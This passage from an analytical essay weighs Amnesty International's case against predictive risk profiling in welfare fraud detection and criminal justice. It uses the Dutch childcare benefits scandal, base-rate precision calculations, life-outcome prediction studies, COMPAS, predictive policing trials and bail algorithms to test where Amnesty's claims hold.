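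The consequences for families depended heavily on what happened after selection. Officials often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small error or a missing document, which left some parents owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach to repayment until October 2019.

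*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* places the wrongful demands between 2013 and 2019. A 2019 audit confirmed the discrimination, and a parliamentary inquiry followed. In January 2021, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned.

The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and more to those who could show greater losses. It later added payments for their children and cancelled many of the families' debts. More than 65,000 parents applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials had to examine individual cases to decide who qualified and how much they had lost, and many families waited years for a final settlement.

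The scandal is strong evidence against using nationality as a risk factor and against treating mistakes as fraud, but weaker evidence against risk models in general. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* stresses that the scandal was much broader than the algorithm and involved the tax authority's whole way of working. If officials had selected parents at random and kept the same repayment rules, they would still have ruined families, though foreign nationals would have been less overrepresented among them.

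### The charge of pseudoscience

Even a good label would not satisfy Amnesty, which also objects to predicting people's behaviour without a tested theory of what causes it. This argument relies heavily on *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024), which starts from the fact that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible patterns, no learning method does better than any other. A method can succeed only if it is based on the assumption that some patterns are more likely than others.

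Developers make assumptions when they choose the label, the inputs and the categories. If they claim to be "letting the data speak", nobody examines these assumptions. Andrews and colleagues argue that acting on a model's output means accepting a causal explanation of it. If the explanation is wrong, the action is likely to cause harm.

Most of their examples involve software that infers character from faces. In one study, Wu and Zhang trained models on fewer than 2,000 identity photographs of Chinese men and reported that the best model could distinguish criminals from other men with about 90 per cent accuracy. In the few photographs they published, the criminals wore black T-shirts and looked glum, while the others wore white collars and jackets and smiled. Andrews and colleagues accept that the model achieved this accuracy but deny that it shows a biological link between a man's face and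 his criminality, because the model could have relied on clothing, expression or age.

This is a convincing criticism of Wu and Zhang, but it does not apply as directly to benefit fraud scores, which Andrews and colleagues did not study. Their closest example is a bank whose algorithm recommends refusing loans to Black applicants. They argue that by following the recommendation, the bank assumes that something about the applicants makes them less likely to repay, and ignores the possibility that the data reflect its own past refusals or unequal repayment terms.

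Amnesty makes a similar argument about Denmark. The Danish benefits authority searches for fraud using data on stays abroad, foreign property and family, which implies a theory that these make fraud more likely. Amnesty says the authority has no systematic evidence for that theory. CNAF, by contrast, has published reasons for its weights. Those reasons may be wrong, but other people can test them. The charge of theory-free prediction therefore fits some agencies much better than others.

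Amnesty's sources also allow more scope for improving such systems than its conclusion does. Andrews and colleagues recommend research standards and safeguards suited to each subject. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports that Andrews, in earlier work, treated the current failings of machine learning as problems of method that better practice could address. Jérémie Sublime's *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects to inferring causes from the correlations found by deep learning, but does not dispute that the correlations are real or that the methods can generalise to new cases. This literature supports stopping a badly founded system but does not show that every possible system must be badly founded.

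### When a forecast is enough

The best reply to Amnesty comes from an economics paper, *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), which compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance would cause rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain.

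They express the difference with a formula. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome. For example, an umbrella is useful if it rains. A forecast of Y helps estimate this term. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, and estimating it requires knowledge of causes. An umbrella does not affect the weather, so its second term is zero.

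The agency could use a correlation without knowing its cause when choosing which old benefit claims to check. A check cannot change whether the agency overpaid someone last year, but it is more useful where an overpayment is likely, just as an umbrella is more useful when rain is likely. Contrary to the claim that acting on a prediction means accepting a causal story, people take umbrellas when a barometer falls without thinking the barometer causes rain.

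But if the agency wants to deter future fraud, or the police want to prevent burglaries, they need evidence about the effects of checks and patrols, which a good forecast doesn't provide. Amnesty's demand for causal evidence is much more persuasive here, particularly because governments often justify risk profiling as a way to reduce fraud and crime.

Amnesty illustrates spurious correlation with ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together because both depend on hot weather. Banning ice cream would not prevent drownings, but a lifeguard service could use ice cream sales to decide when to put more staff on the beach. A correlation that arose by chance would not help the lifeguards, because it would probably vanish in new data. Amnesty calls both kinds spurious, although only chance correlations are necessarily bad for forecasting. It also says that policies do not always need proof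 of causation, but that correlation alone cannot justify restricting people's rights.

Knowing the cause still helps a forecaster see when a correlation will stop working. If the beach shop halves its prices, ice cream sales will rise without more people going swimming. For a similar reason, CNAF built a separate model for the months after France introduced pre-filled income declarations.

The economists' argument also depends on a good label. Their health policy example concerned older Americans who died too soon after a hip or knee replacement to benefit from it. Researchers can establish deaths with far more confidence than intent to defraud. The umbrella argument does not support an agency that predicts mistakes and uses those predictions to look for fraud.

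Finally, unlike an umbrella taken out on a dry day, a family can be harmed by an investigation that finds nothing. An economist can include this harm in the payoff, and a careful agency would. But Amnesty also thinks that treating someone as a suspect without individual grounds is a wrong that savings elsewhere cannot cancel out, and better forecasting would not answer that objection.

Some of the same economists have since made a stronger case for prediction. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the returns on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in each case. They called for more development and careful evaluation, but did not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programmes.

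### The parallel with eugenics

Amnesty compares modern risk profiling with eugenics, the movement that sought to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped found modern statistics, were eugenicists and developed some of their methods to advance eugenics. Pearson wanted correlation to replace the idea of causation. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrant children in Britain that presented a hostile judgement about immigrants as the result of neutral measurement. Pearson claimed to have no political, religious or social prejudices.

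Amnesty sees the same trust in numbers in parts of machine learning, but says it would be cynical to accuse today's developers of bad faith. It also acknowledges that eugenicists linked race to crime openly, whereas risk profiling often does so indirectly.

The shared history does not show that a particular risk score is invalid. Medical researchers use correlation coefficients, and Pearson's racism does not make their results wrong. The history matters to a score's validity only if a modern agency repeats one of the eugenicists' mistakes, such as treating a record shaped by unequal treatment as a measure of people's nature. An agency comes close to this mistake if it claims to measure a person's propensity for fraud, but not if it estimates whether a household has received €600 too much.

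The history still matters when a forecast is accurate, because the explanation attached to it can be false and the resulting policy unjust. *The Nooscope manifested* recounts how the statistician Frederick Hoffman published a 330-page report for insurers in 1896 that linked being a Black American with a short life expectancy. Black Americans did die younger on average, so the correlation was useful for forecasting. But Hoffman attributed it to race itself and largely dismissed their living conditions. His report helped insurers justify refusing to cover Black Americans.

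### What happens when the label changes

Amnesty argues that technical changes cannot fix risk profiling because the bias comes from society. In two American studies, researchers kept much of the data but changed what a model predicts, and both studies found large effects.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs. At the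 score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra-care programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined health and costs, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent.

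Amnesty cites healthcare costs as a poor proxy for healthcare needs, and the experiment shows that a better proxy can make a large difference. However, a benefit agency has no record of claimants' intent comparable to the hospital's fairly direct measure of illness. A high score also brings a claimant under suspicion, whereas it brought a patient help.

The second study is closer to risk profiling because it concerned tax enforcement. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

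Audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes, were an important source of the gap. Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants. These audits also fall heavily on the poor. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a spike in audit rates among taxpayers with almost no income, and attributed at least half of it to checks on eligibility for the credit. The spike almost disappeared when the researchers excluded audits of credit claimants with less than $25,000 of business income.

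Elzayn and colleagues used the results of random audits to simulate other ways of selecting credit claimants for audit. A model designed to find as much unpaid tax as possible did not select Black taxpayers at higher rates. Models designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to detect wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, tended to select them more often.

Suppose 40 per cent of people in one group owe extra tax, an average of $2,000 each, and 20 per cent in another group owe an average of $10,000 each. A model that predicts whether someone owes anything will rank the first group higher for audit. A model that predicts the amount owed will rank the second group higher, because the average audit there would find $2,000, compared with $800 in the first group. The first model would have higher precision, but audits based on it would recover less money.

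These results contradict the strong claim that no technical change helps. They fit better with another of Amnesty's arguments, that a system's goal can produce discrimination even when the data are flawless. If the goal has this much influence, choosing a different one can reduce the harm. But the tax results came from simulations, and Elzayn and colleagues found that limiting audits of more complex returns tended to increase the disparity. A fairer selection might therefore require the IRS to do more of its most time-consuming audits.

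Nor is predicting larger sums a general cure, since CNAF's €600 minimum tends to direct its checks towards people who depend heavily on benefits.

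## How accurate the predictions are and whether acting on them works

Even if an agency's labels were perfect, most of the people its model flags could be innocent, because most claimants are honest. Suppose a city pays benefits to 30,000 people and 2 per cent of them, or 600, are committing fraud. The city's model correctly flags 80 per cent of those 600, which is 480 people. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 29,400 claimants, which is 2,940 people. Of the 3,420 people flagged, 14 per cent have committed fraud.

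| Method | People checked | Frauds found | Innocent people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 3,420 | 480 | 2,940 |
| The same number of random checks | 3,420 | 68 | 3,352 |
| Random checks until they find as much fraud | 24,000 | 480 | 23,520 |

The model finds seven times as much fraud as random checks would, which the city can cite when deciding how to allocate a fixed number of checks. But 86 per cent of the people the model selects are innocent, and Amnesty can cite that figure to argue that officials should not treat a flag as proof of fraud.

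The table also doesn't show whether the same people are picked year after year. A model with fixed weights could easily pick the same innocent person five years in a row, because someone whose circumstances stay the same keeps the same score. A random draw of this size would hardly ever do that.

The precision of the model depends on the base rate as well as on the model itself:

precision = (share of fraud caught × base rate) / (share of fraud caught × base rate + share of innocent people flagged × (1 − base rate))

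Here the precision is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14 per cent. Governments often don't know the base rate. Amnesty International quotes Lighthouse Reports' finding that consulting firms put welfare fraud at nearly 5 per cent of spending, while some national auditors estimate 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. These are shares of spending, not of claimants. But if 5 per cent of the city's claimants were cheating, the same model would have a precision of 30 per cent, and if 0.3 per cent were, its precision would be about 2 per cent. A city that relied on the consultants' estimate could therefore greatly overestimate the model's precision.

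Overall accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. The city's model classifies 90 per cent of claimants correctly. A model that classified every claimant as innocent would be correct in 98 per cent of cases but would find no fraud.

### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch education ministry defended the risk profile that its student finance agency, DUO, used to choose which students to check for misuse of grants. Among students the profile selected, between 28 and 39 per cent of checks found an incorrect claim or fraud, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 per cent in a random sample. Checks based on the profile were therefore roughly seven to eleven times as likely to find a problem. The ministry continued to call the profile more effective even after concluding that it was discriminatory.

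Amnesty replies that a system that is wrong more than six times out of ten is a "severe operational failure". Whether it is depends on what happens to the selected students. If an agency asks for proof of address and does nothing more, a hit rate of 39 per cent is high. If investigators question a student's neighbours or stop the grant while they investigate, even a much higher hit rate might not be enough. Amnesty calls the unsuccessful checks wrongful accusations, which describes these investigations much better than it describes a request for proof of address.

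Amnesty's statistical objection is weaker. Amnesty argues that when fraud is very rare, "almost any targeted selection mechanism" is guaranteed to find more of it than random selection. This is wrong, because a profile beats random selection only if its criteria are connected with the outcome or if investigators look harder at the people it selects. If an agency checked everyone born in March, for example, it would find fraud at about the base rate, however low that was. Amnesty is right, though, that a low base rate guarantees that even a good profile will select many innocent people.

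Amnesty also says that a simple correlation is not a meaningful indicator of how likely someone is to break a rule. The DUO figures suggest otherwise, if officials checked both groups of students in the same way. The figures do not show why the selected students had more incorrect claims, or whether the ministry was entitled to use its criteria.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Amnesty relies on the Fragile Families Challenge to support its view that human lives are too complex to predict. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues published the results of this scientific competition in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers gave 160 teams data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered the families from the child's birth to age 9, and the teams were asked to predict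 six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams could check their models only against families whose outcomes the organisers had withheld.

The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

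A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best model for grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than that from guessing the average. The best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four variables. The teams tended to mispredict outcomes for the same families, whatever methods they used.

This is good evidence that a rich dataset and a sophisticated method do not guarantee an accurate forecast. The implications for choosing whom to check are less clear, because a model with a low R² can still rank people usefully when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that 6 per cent of families in the training data had been evicted, and warns that R² is hard to compare between outcomes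 with different base rates. Suppose a model could separate a fifth of families, who had a 20 per cent chance of eviction, from the rest, who had a 2.5 per cent chance. Its R² would be only 0.09, yet a charity with enough money to help a fifth of the families could use it to reach two-thirds of those facing eviction. Four out of five families the model flagged would not be evicted, so a flag would be a bad reason to treat any family as certain to lose its home.

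Four years later, some of the same researchers tried to find out why the predictions had failed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, describe 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

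E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, arises because people with identical records can have different outcomes. The second part, learning error, arises because the model has not correctly learned the average outcome for people with a given record. A better algorithm can reduce only learning error.

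In interviews, the researchers found several sources of irreducible error. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles usually did well at an online school, but he spent the one term that counted playing video games in his basement. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75. In another case, the survey missed support that a girl they call Lola already had. Her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. Her grades were well above the prediction. The researchers did not find a few extra survey questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

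Irreducible error depends on the task, so collecting different information or predicting a different outcome changes the limit on accuracy. The length of the forecast matters too. Six years passed between the last information about Bella and the outcome, which left time for her father to die. There is no such gap when a benefits agency looks for an overpayment that has already happened. The agency can still lack the information it needs, but it would not fail for the reason the forecast about Bella did. The competition is therefore better evidence against forecasting which children will become criminals than against choosing which of last year's claims to check.

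### Predicting re-arrest

Researchers have studied predictions of reoffending far more closely than predictions of benefit fraud. Courts in the United States use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with the judgement of people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS,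 which has 137.

Amnesty cites the result in its discussion of COMPAS but does not mention the reply by Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only a few facts, all highly relevant, and participants were told after each answer whether they were right, whereas a judge gets a thick file and may never find out whether a prediction was right. Participants also did not have to allow for a low base rate, because 48 per cent of the defendants had been re-arrested.

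Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases. Under the original conditions, they got almost the same result. In the other three sets, the algorithms did better than the participants. One of these sets covered re-arrest for violent crime, where the base rate was 11 per cent. COMPAS was right in 89 per cent of these cases, people who received feedback in 83 per cent, and people without feedback in 60 per cent. The participants consistently overestimated the risk, although the researchers had told them the base rate.

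The 89 per cent accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody would be re-arrested. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. In one set of defendants, 9 per cent went back to prison. When participants ranked them using detailed descriptions but no feedback, the half they considered riskier contained 58 per cent of those who later went back, hardly better than chance. An existing risk assessment tool put 74 per cent of them in the riskier half, and a model the researchers fitted themselves put 80 per cent there.

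This is a real advantage for the algorithms, but even with the existing tool, only about 13 per cent of the people in the riskier half went back to prison. The result supports using the tool to decide who gets extra help from a probation officer more than using it to keep someone in prison. Researchers from the earlier study disputed the findings of Lin and colleagues, Scientific American reported in 2020.

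Studies of how well models rank people by risk often use a measure called AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, puts the typical AUC of models that predict reoffending at 0.74, which means ranking about a quarter of such pairs the wrong way round. It also reports that simple logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods.

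All these figures measure how well a tool predicts a new arrest or a return to prison, so they don't show how well it predicts crimes the police never discover.

### The claim that no AI could ever do it

Amnesty points to the poor results of existing systems, but also says that predicting criminality, the course of someone's life or their propensity to commit benefit fraud is among the tasks for which "no AI developed for the task can ever possibly work". It draws on the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane to argue that people are complex and changing, so nobody can predict their behaviour precisely even in principle. It also draws on Deborah Raji and colleagues to argue that the data needed to predict crime properly do not exist and never will.

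Amnesty's claim that these systems do not work has considerable support if "work" means reliably identifying the individuals who will break a rule. But the claim is false if a system only has to select better than chance, because the DUO profile did so and even Rotterdam's weak model did somewhat better than random selection.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the disappointing results of the Fragile Families Challenge came from an unlucky choice of outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they used the same American study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a regression that used a single variable, the chosen models had a median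 gain in R² of 0.01.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether a child's biological parents were married to each other. Both tend to persist, and the survey had recorded them earlier. This range counts against a general claim about human complexity, since a family's income is surely the product of a complex social system. The results also come from the kinds of machine learning that agencies commonly use. Cantrell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how newer models, such as those trained in advance on many different tables of data, would perform on this task.

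A Dutch competition used newer methods and data closer to what a modern government has. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used official registers covering the whole population, with information on income, education, housing, benefits and family ties, and could train their models on about 4 million people. The other source was a survey that also asked about health, values and relationships, but had known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

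The best model based on the registers identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child. Of the people it predicted would have one, 55 per cent did, compared with 15 per cent of people overall. The entries included a language model trained on descriptions of people's lives and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events. Neither beat the best model made of decision trees. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved performance.

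The small survey produced better predictions than the much larger registers, largely because it included a question about whether people intended to have a child. This is a bad sign for fraud detection, where intention matters just as much but an agency can't get an honest answer by asking. The birth model also wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the people who did not have a child, so it is roughly comparable to the city's invented model. If a model with the same error rates were used to predict something that only 2 per cent of people did, about 13 per cent of the people it flagged would be flagged correctly.

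The Dutch researchers also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated a population in which they knew everyone's age, relationship and intentions, and only contraceptive failure and the biology of conception and pregnancy were random. Even a model with full knowledge of the other factors could not have predicted every birth. They measured this limit with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases a model finds and has a maximum of 1. The best register model scored 0.59, while the estimated limit was between 0.88 and 0.96. The true limit is probably lower, because the estimate excludes other chance events, such as losing a job or meeting a partner. But given the gap, the experiment does not rule out that better data or methods could improve the predictions.

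Two other studies suggest that newer methods can extract information that older ones miss. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. The model was three times as good as the best older method at predicting an event and its timing together. This gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy has already reached a fixed limit, although most of the model's forecasts could still be wrong if the older method was poor. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by British people born in 1958 to show that ordinary writing can contain information about a person's later education, although the result may not apply to pupils today.

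None of these studies predicted benefit fraud or crime, so they can't settle how predictable those are, but they do make "can ever possibly work" look like an overstatement. In its own account of its method, Amnesty mentions a more cautious 2025 paper, "On the unknowable limits to prediction" by Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal. The argument that agencies will never have adequate data is stronger than the argument from complexity, because it rests on a problem particular to fraud and crime. Researchers can eventually count the births, but an agency has no comparable way to count the claimants who cheated without being caught.

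### From a good prediction to a better result

Governments usually use risk profiling to reduce crime or fraud, but an accurate prediction does neither by itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from other fields. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that an advising programme guided by data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. In Wisconsin, a system that warned schools which pupils were likely to drop out seems to have had little or no effect. In a large trial with unemployed people, officials largely ignored software recommendations about which programme would help each person.

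Detection rates can rise while fraud gets worse. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Amnesty cites, has argued that profiling can have this effect because people respond to their chances of getting caught. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 employees and 10,000 self-employed people and checks 1,000 of them at random. Under these checks, 4 per cent of the self-employed and 2 per cent of the employees cheat, a total of 600 people, and the agency finds about 30 of them. It then moves all 1,000 checks to the self-employed. Their rate of cheating falls to 3.5 per cent, but employees realise they are no longer being checked, and theirs rises to 3 per cent. The agency now finds about 35 cheats, but the total has risen to 650.

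These numbers are invented, and the effect would go the other way if the self-employed responded more strongly to checks than the employees did. An agency can't tell from its hit rate which is happening. It would have to measure fraud in the whole population before and after the change, for example with random checks.

### Trials of predictive policing

Police forces have tested predictions about places more rigorously than predictions about people. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a seven-month experiment in which some districts used statistical forecasts of where property crime would occur and others used ordinary maps of recent crime. Priscillia Hunt and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups. The trial was small and the districts did not carry out the plan consistently, so it could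 not show whether the forecasts were useless or the police had failed to use them properly.

A trial in Los Angeles had a more favourable result. On randomly chosen days, officers received maps of likely crime locations from either an algorithm or a crime analyst. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that the algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, patrols using the algorithm's maps were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4 per cent, while patrols using the analyst's maps had no significant effect.

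This trial is the best evidence that more accurate forecasts of where crime will happen can reduce it, but several of the researchers had an interest in PredPol, the company that sold the software. The estimated reduction also depended on how much time officers spent in each place, which, unlike the maps, was not assigned at random.

In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first, officers were told which small areas the software rated as risky. Marked police cars patrolled those areas in the second group and unmarked cars did so in the third, while the fourth carried on as usual. The researchers reported in 2021 that property crime in the areas with marked cars was 31 per cent lower than expected, but so few crimes occurred in such small areas that the result was not statistically significant. The other two approaches had no meaningful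 effect, and none of the three clearly reduced violent crime. Since unmarked cars went to similarly chosen places without the same result, any benefit probably came from people seeing the police. The trial did not test whether marked cars would have done as well in places picked by an experienced officer.

The three trials support a more modest conclusion than Amnesty's claim that research shows predictive policing has failed to reduce or prevent crime. One found no effect, one found a moderate reduction, and one found a possible reduction too uncertain to rely on. Police forces that promised a large fall in crime lacked evidence for it. But the trials do not establish that predictive policing has no effect, particularly because they were small.

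The evidence on lists of risky people is less favourable to the police. To help prevent shootings, Chicago's police department drew up a list in 2013 of the 426 people it considered most likely to be involved in gun violence, partly because of their links to people who had been killed. Jessica Saunders and colleagues found in 2016 that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to help the people on the list, and the researchers suggested that detectives may have used it to find suspects after a shooting.

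The study was not a randomised trial, so hidden differences between the groups could have affected the result, but it is still strong evidence that the pilot did not achieve its purpose. It also shows why arrests are a poor measure of success. A police department could have cited the extra arrests as proof that its list worked, even though the people on it were just as likely to be shot.

### Bail in a simulation and in Kentucky

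When American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they have to predict whether the person will come back to court and stay out of trouble. In 2018, several of the economists who wrote the umbrella paper tested whether an algorithm could do this better. Nobody knows what a defendant who stayed in jail would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that New York City judges see similar defendants but differ in how many they release. They started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had the algorithm choose which of them a stricter judge should have jailed. They then compared its choices with those of the stricter judges.

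According to Lundberg and colleagues' summary, the study estimated that replacing judges with the algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 40 per cent without increasing crime. In this case, better predictions would keep people out of jail, which is nearly the opposite of what Amnesty fears. Amnesty's proposed ban would still cover the algorithm because it estimates how likely people are to offend.

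The estimate assumes that somebody acts on the predictions, but judges may not keep doing so. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail, and encouraged them to release people with low or moderate scores without asking for money. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges did change how they set bail, but that the number of people released increased only slightly. The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial did not fall.

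Amnesty cites Stevenson to support its statement that tools for predicting reoffending have had little or no useful impact. That is a fair use of her study, but the finding shows little about how accurate the scores were, because judges often set them aside. Requiring judges to follow the scores would test the algorithm better, but it would also remove the human decision that governments usually offer as a safeguard.

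It is hard to tell how much risk assessments contributed to large falls in detention elsewhere. New Jersey introduced them in 2017 as part of a move away from cash bail, and far fewer people now wait in jail for their trials. But Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that such tools often come with other reforms. If a state stops requiring cash bail, many defendants who couldn't have paid it will be released whether or not they have been given a risk score.

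### Claims about savings

Governments also defend risk profiling as a way to save money. In 2023 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions planned to spend about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, including machine learning, to tackle fraud and error. The department expected this to help save about £1.6 billion by March 2031. That forecast amounts to more than £20 for every pound invested, but the software itself might account for only part of the savings.

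After a pilot, the department assumed that nearly two-thirds of the housing benefit claims its algorithm rated as high-risk would turn out to be wrong. In three years of actual use, only about a third were, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and reported by the Guardian in 2024. More than 200,000 people went through a check although their claims were correct. The checks could still be worth the money if one in three finds a wrong claim, but any savings estimate based on the pilot would have been almost twice as high as it should have been.

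In the invented city, a reported saving can turn out to be a loss. Suppose each of its 3,420 checks costs £150, for a total of £513,000, and each of the 480 frauds involves £2,000. The city can report that it identified £960,000 of fraud and gained £447,000. If it recovers only half of that £960,000, it loses £33,000. Random checks would do much worse, identifying only about £137,000 of fraud for the same cost. But a city whose caseworkers already choose whom to check should compare the model with their results, not with a random draw.

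To show how much a model saves, a government would therefore have to publish how many people it checked, how much money it recovered, how much it saved by stopping mistaken payments, what the checks and appeals cost, and what another way of choosing whom to check would have achieved with the same staff. The calculation should also include losses to people with correct claims, who may lose days of work looking for documents or go without money during an investigation. Those losses do not appear in a benefits agency's budget.

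Amnesty reports that two Dutch official bodies have reached similar conclusions about the evidence. In 2025 the scientific advisory board of the national police said that thorough evaluations were often missing, and advised the force to stop developing systems that predict individual behaviour. The police leadership rejected the advice, saying it could not ignore developments in AI. In May 2026 a state committee on discrimination and racism found little convincing evidence that data-driven profiling is efficient.

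This lack of evidence supports Amnesty's demand that states show their systems achieve their purpose. But Amnesty goes too far in treating higher detection rates as almost irrelevant. Higher rates help an agency correct payments, although they are poor evidence of deterrence. Amnesty also points out that most criminal justice interventions have no lasting effect when researchers test them rigorously. That is a reason to doubt promises about risk profiling, but also about whatever a government adopts in its place.

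### Better predictions or more staff

Amnesty also makes an economic argument, saying recent evidence suggests that when resources are limited, increasing them is more efficient than using predictions, even accurate ones. Its main source, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023), compares the benefits of better predictions with those of giving more people access to a service. The paper's results are mainly theoretical. They give conditions under which one improvement is worth more than the other, but do not show that adding resources is always better.

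*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), a later study with a similar approach, considers an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need but can screen only part of the population. It compares screening slightly more people with making slightly better predictions. In its basic model, screening more people helps at least as much as improving predictions when the predictions have an R² between 0.15 and 0.85 and the share of people the agency can screen is no larger than the share it is trying to reach. The study puts current systems at an R² of about 0.2, where screening more people usually helps more. But better predictions help most when R² is close to 0 or 1, so an agency with hardly any useful information could gain a great deal from its first reasonable model.

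Even where extra capacity brings the larger gain, improving the model may bring more gain per pound, so a government would have to compare the costs of hiring staff and improving the model. Perdomo's question also concerns goods and services that people benefit from receiving. When a charity screens more families, those that turn out not to need help have lost little, but a benefits agency that hires more inspectors checks more people who have done nothing wrong. If the invented city doubled its random checks to 6,840, it would find about 137 frauds, still far fewer than the model's 480, and investigate 6,703 innocent people.

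## Why some groups are selected more often

When an agency uses risk scores to decide whom to check, it usually checks some groups at higher rates than others. Random checks reach every group at the same rate, though they may find little fraud. Amnesty International considers unequal selection inherent in risk profiling, but the inequality has several causes, and an agency could remove some much more easily than others.

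### Nationality, postcodes and other traces of origin

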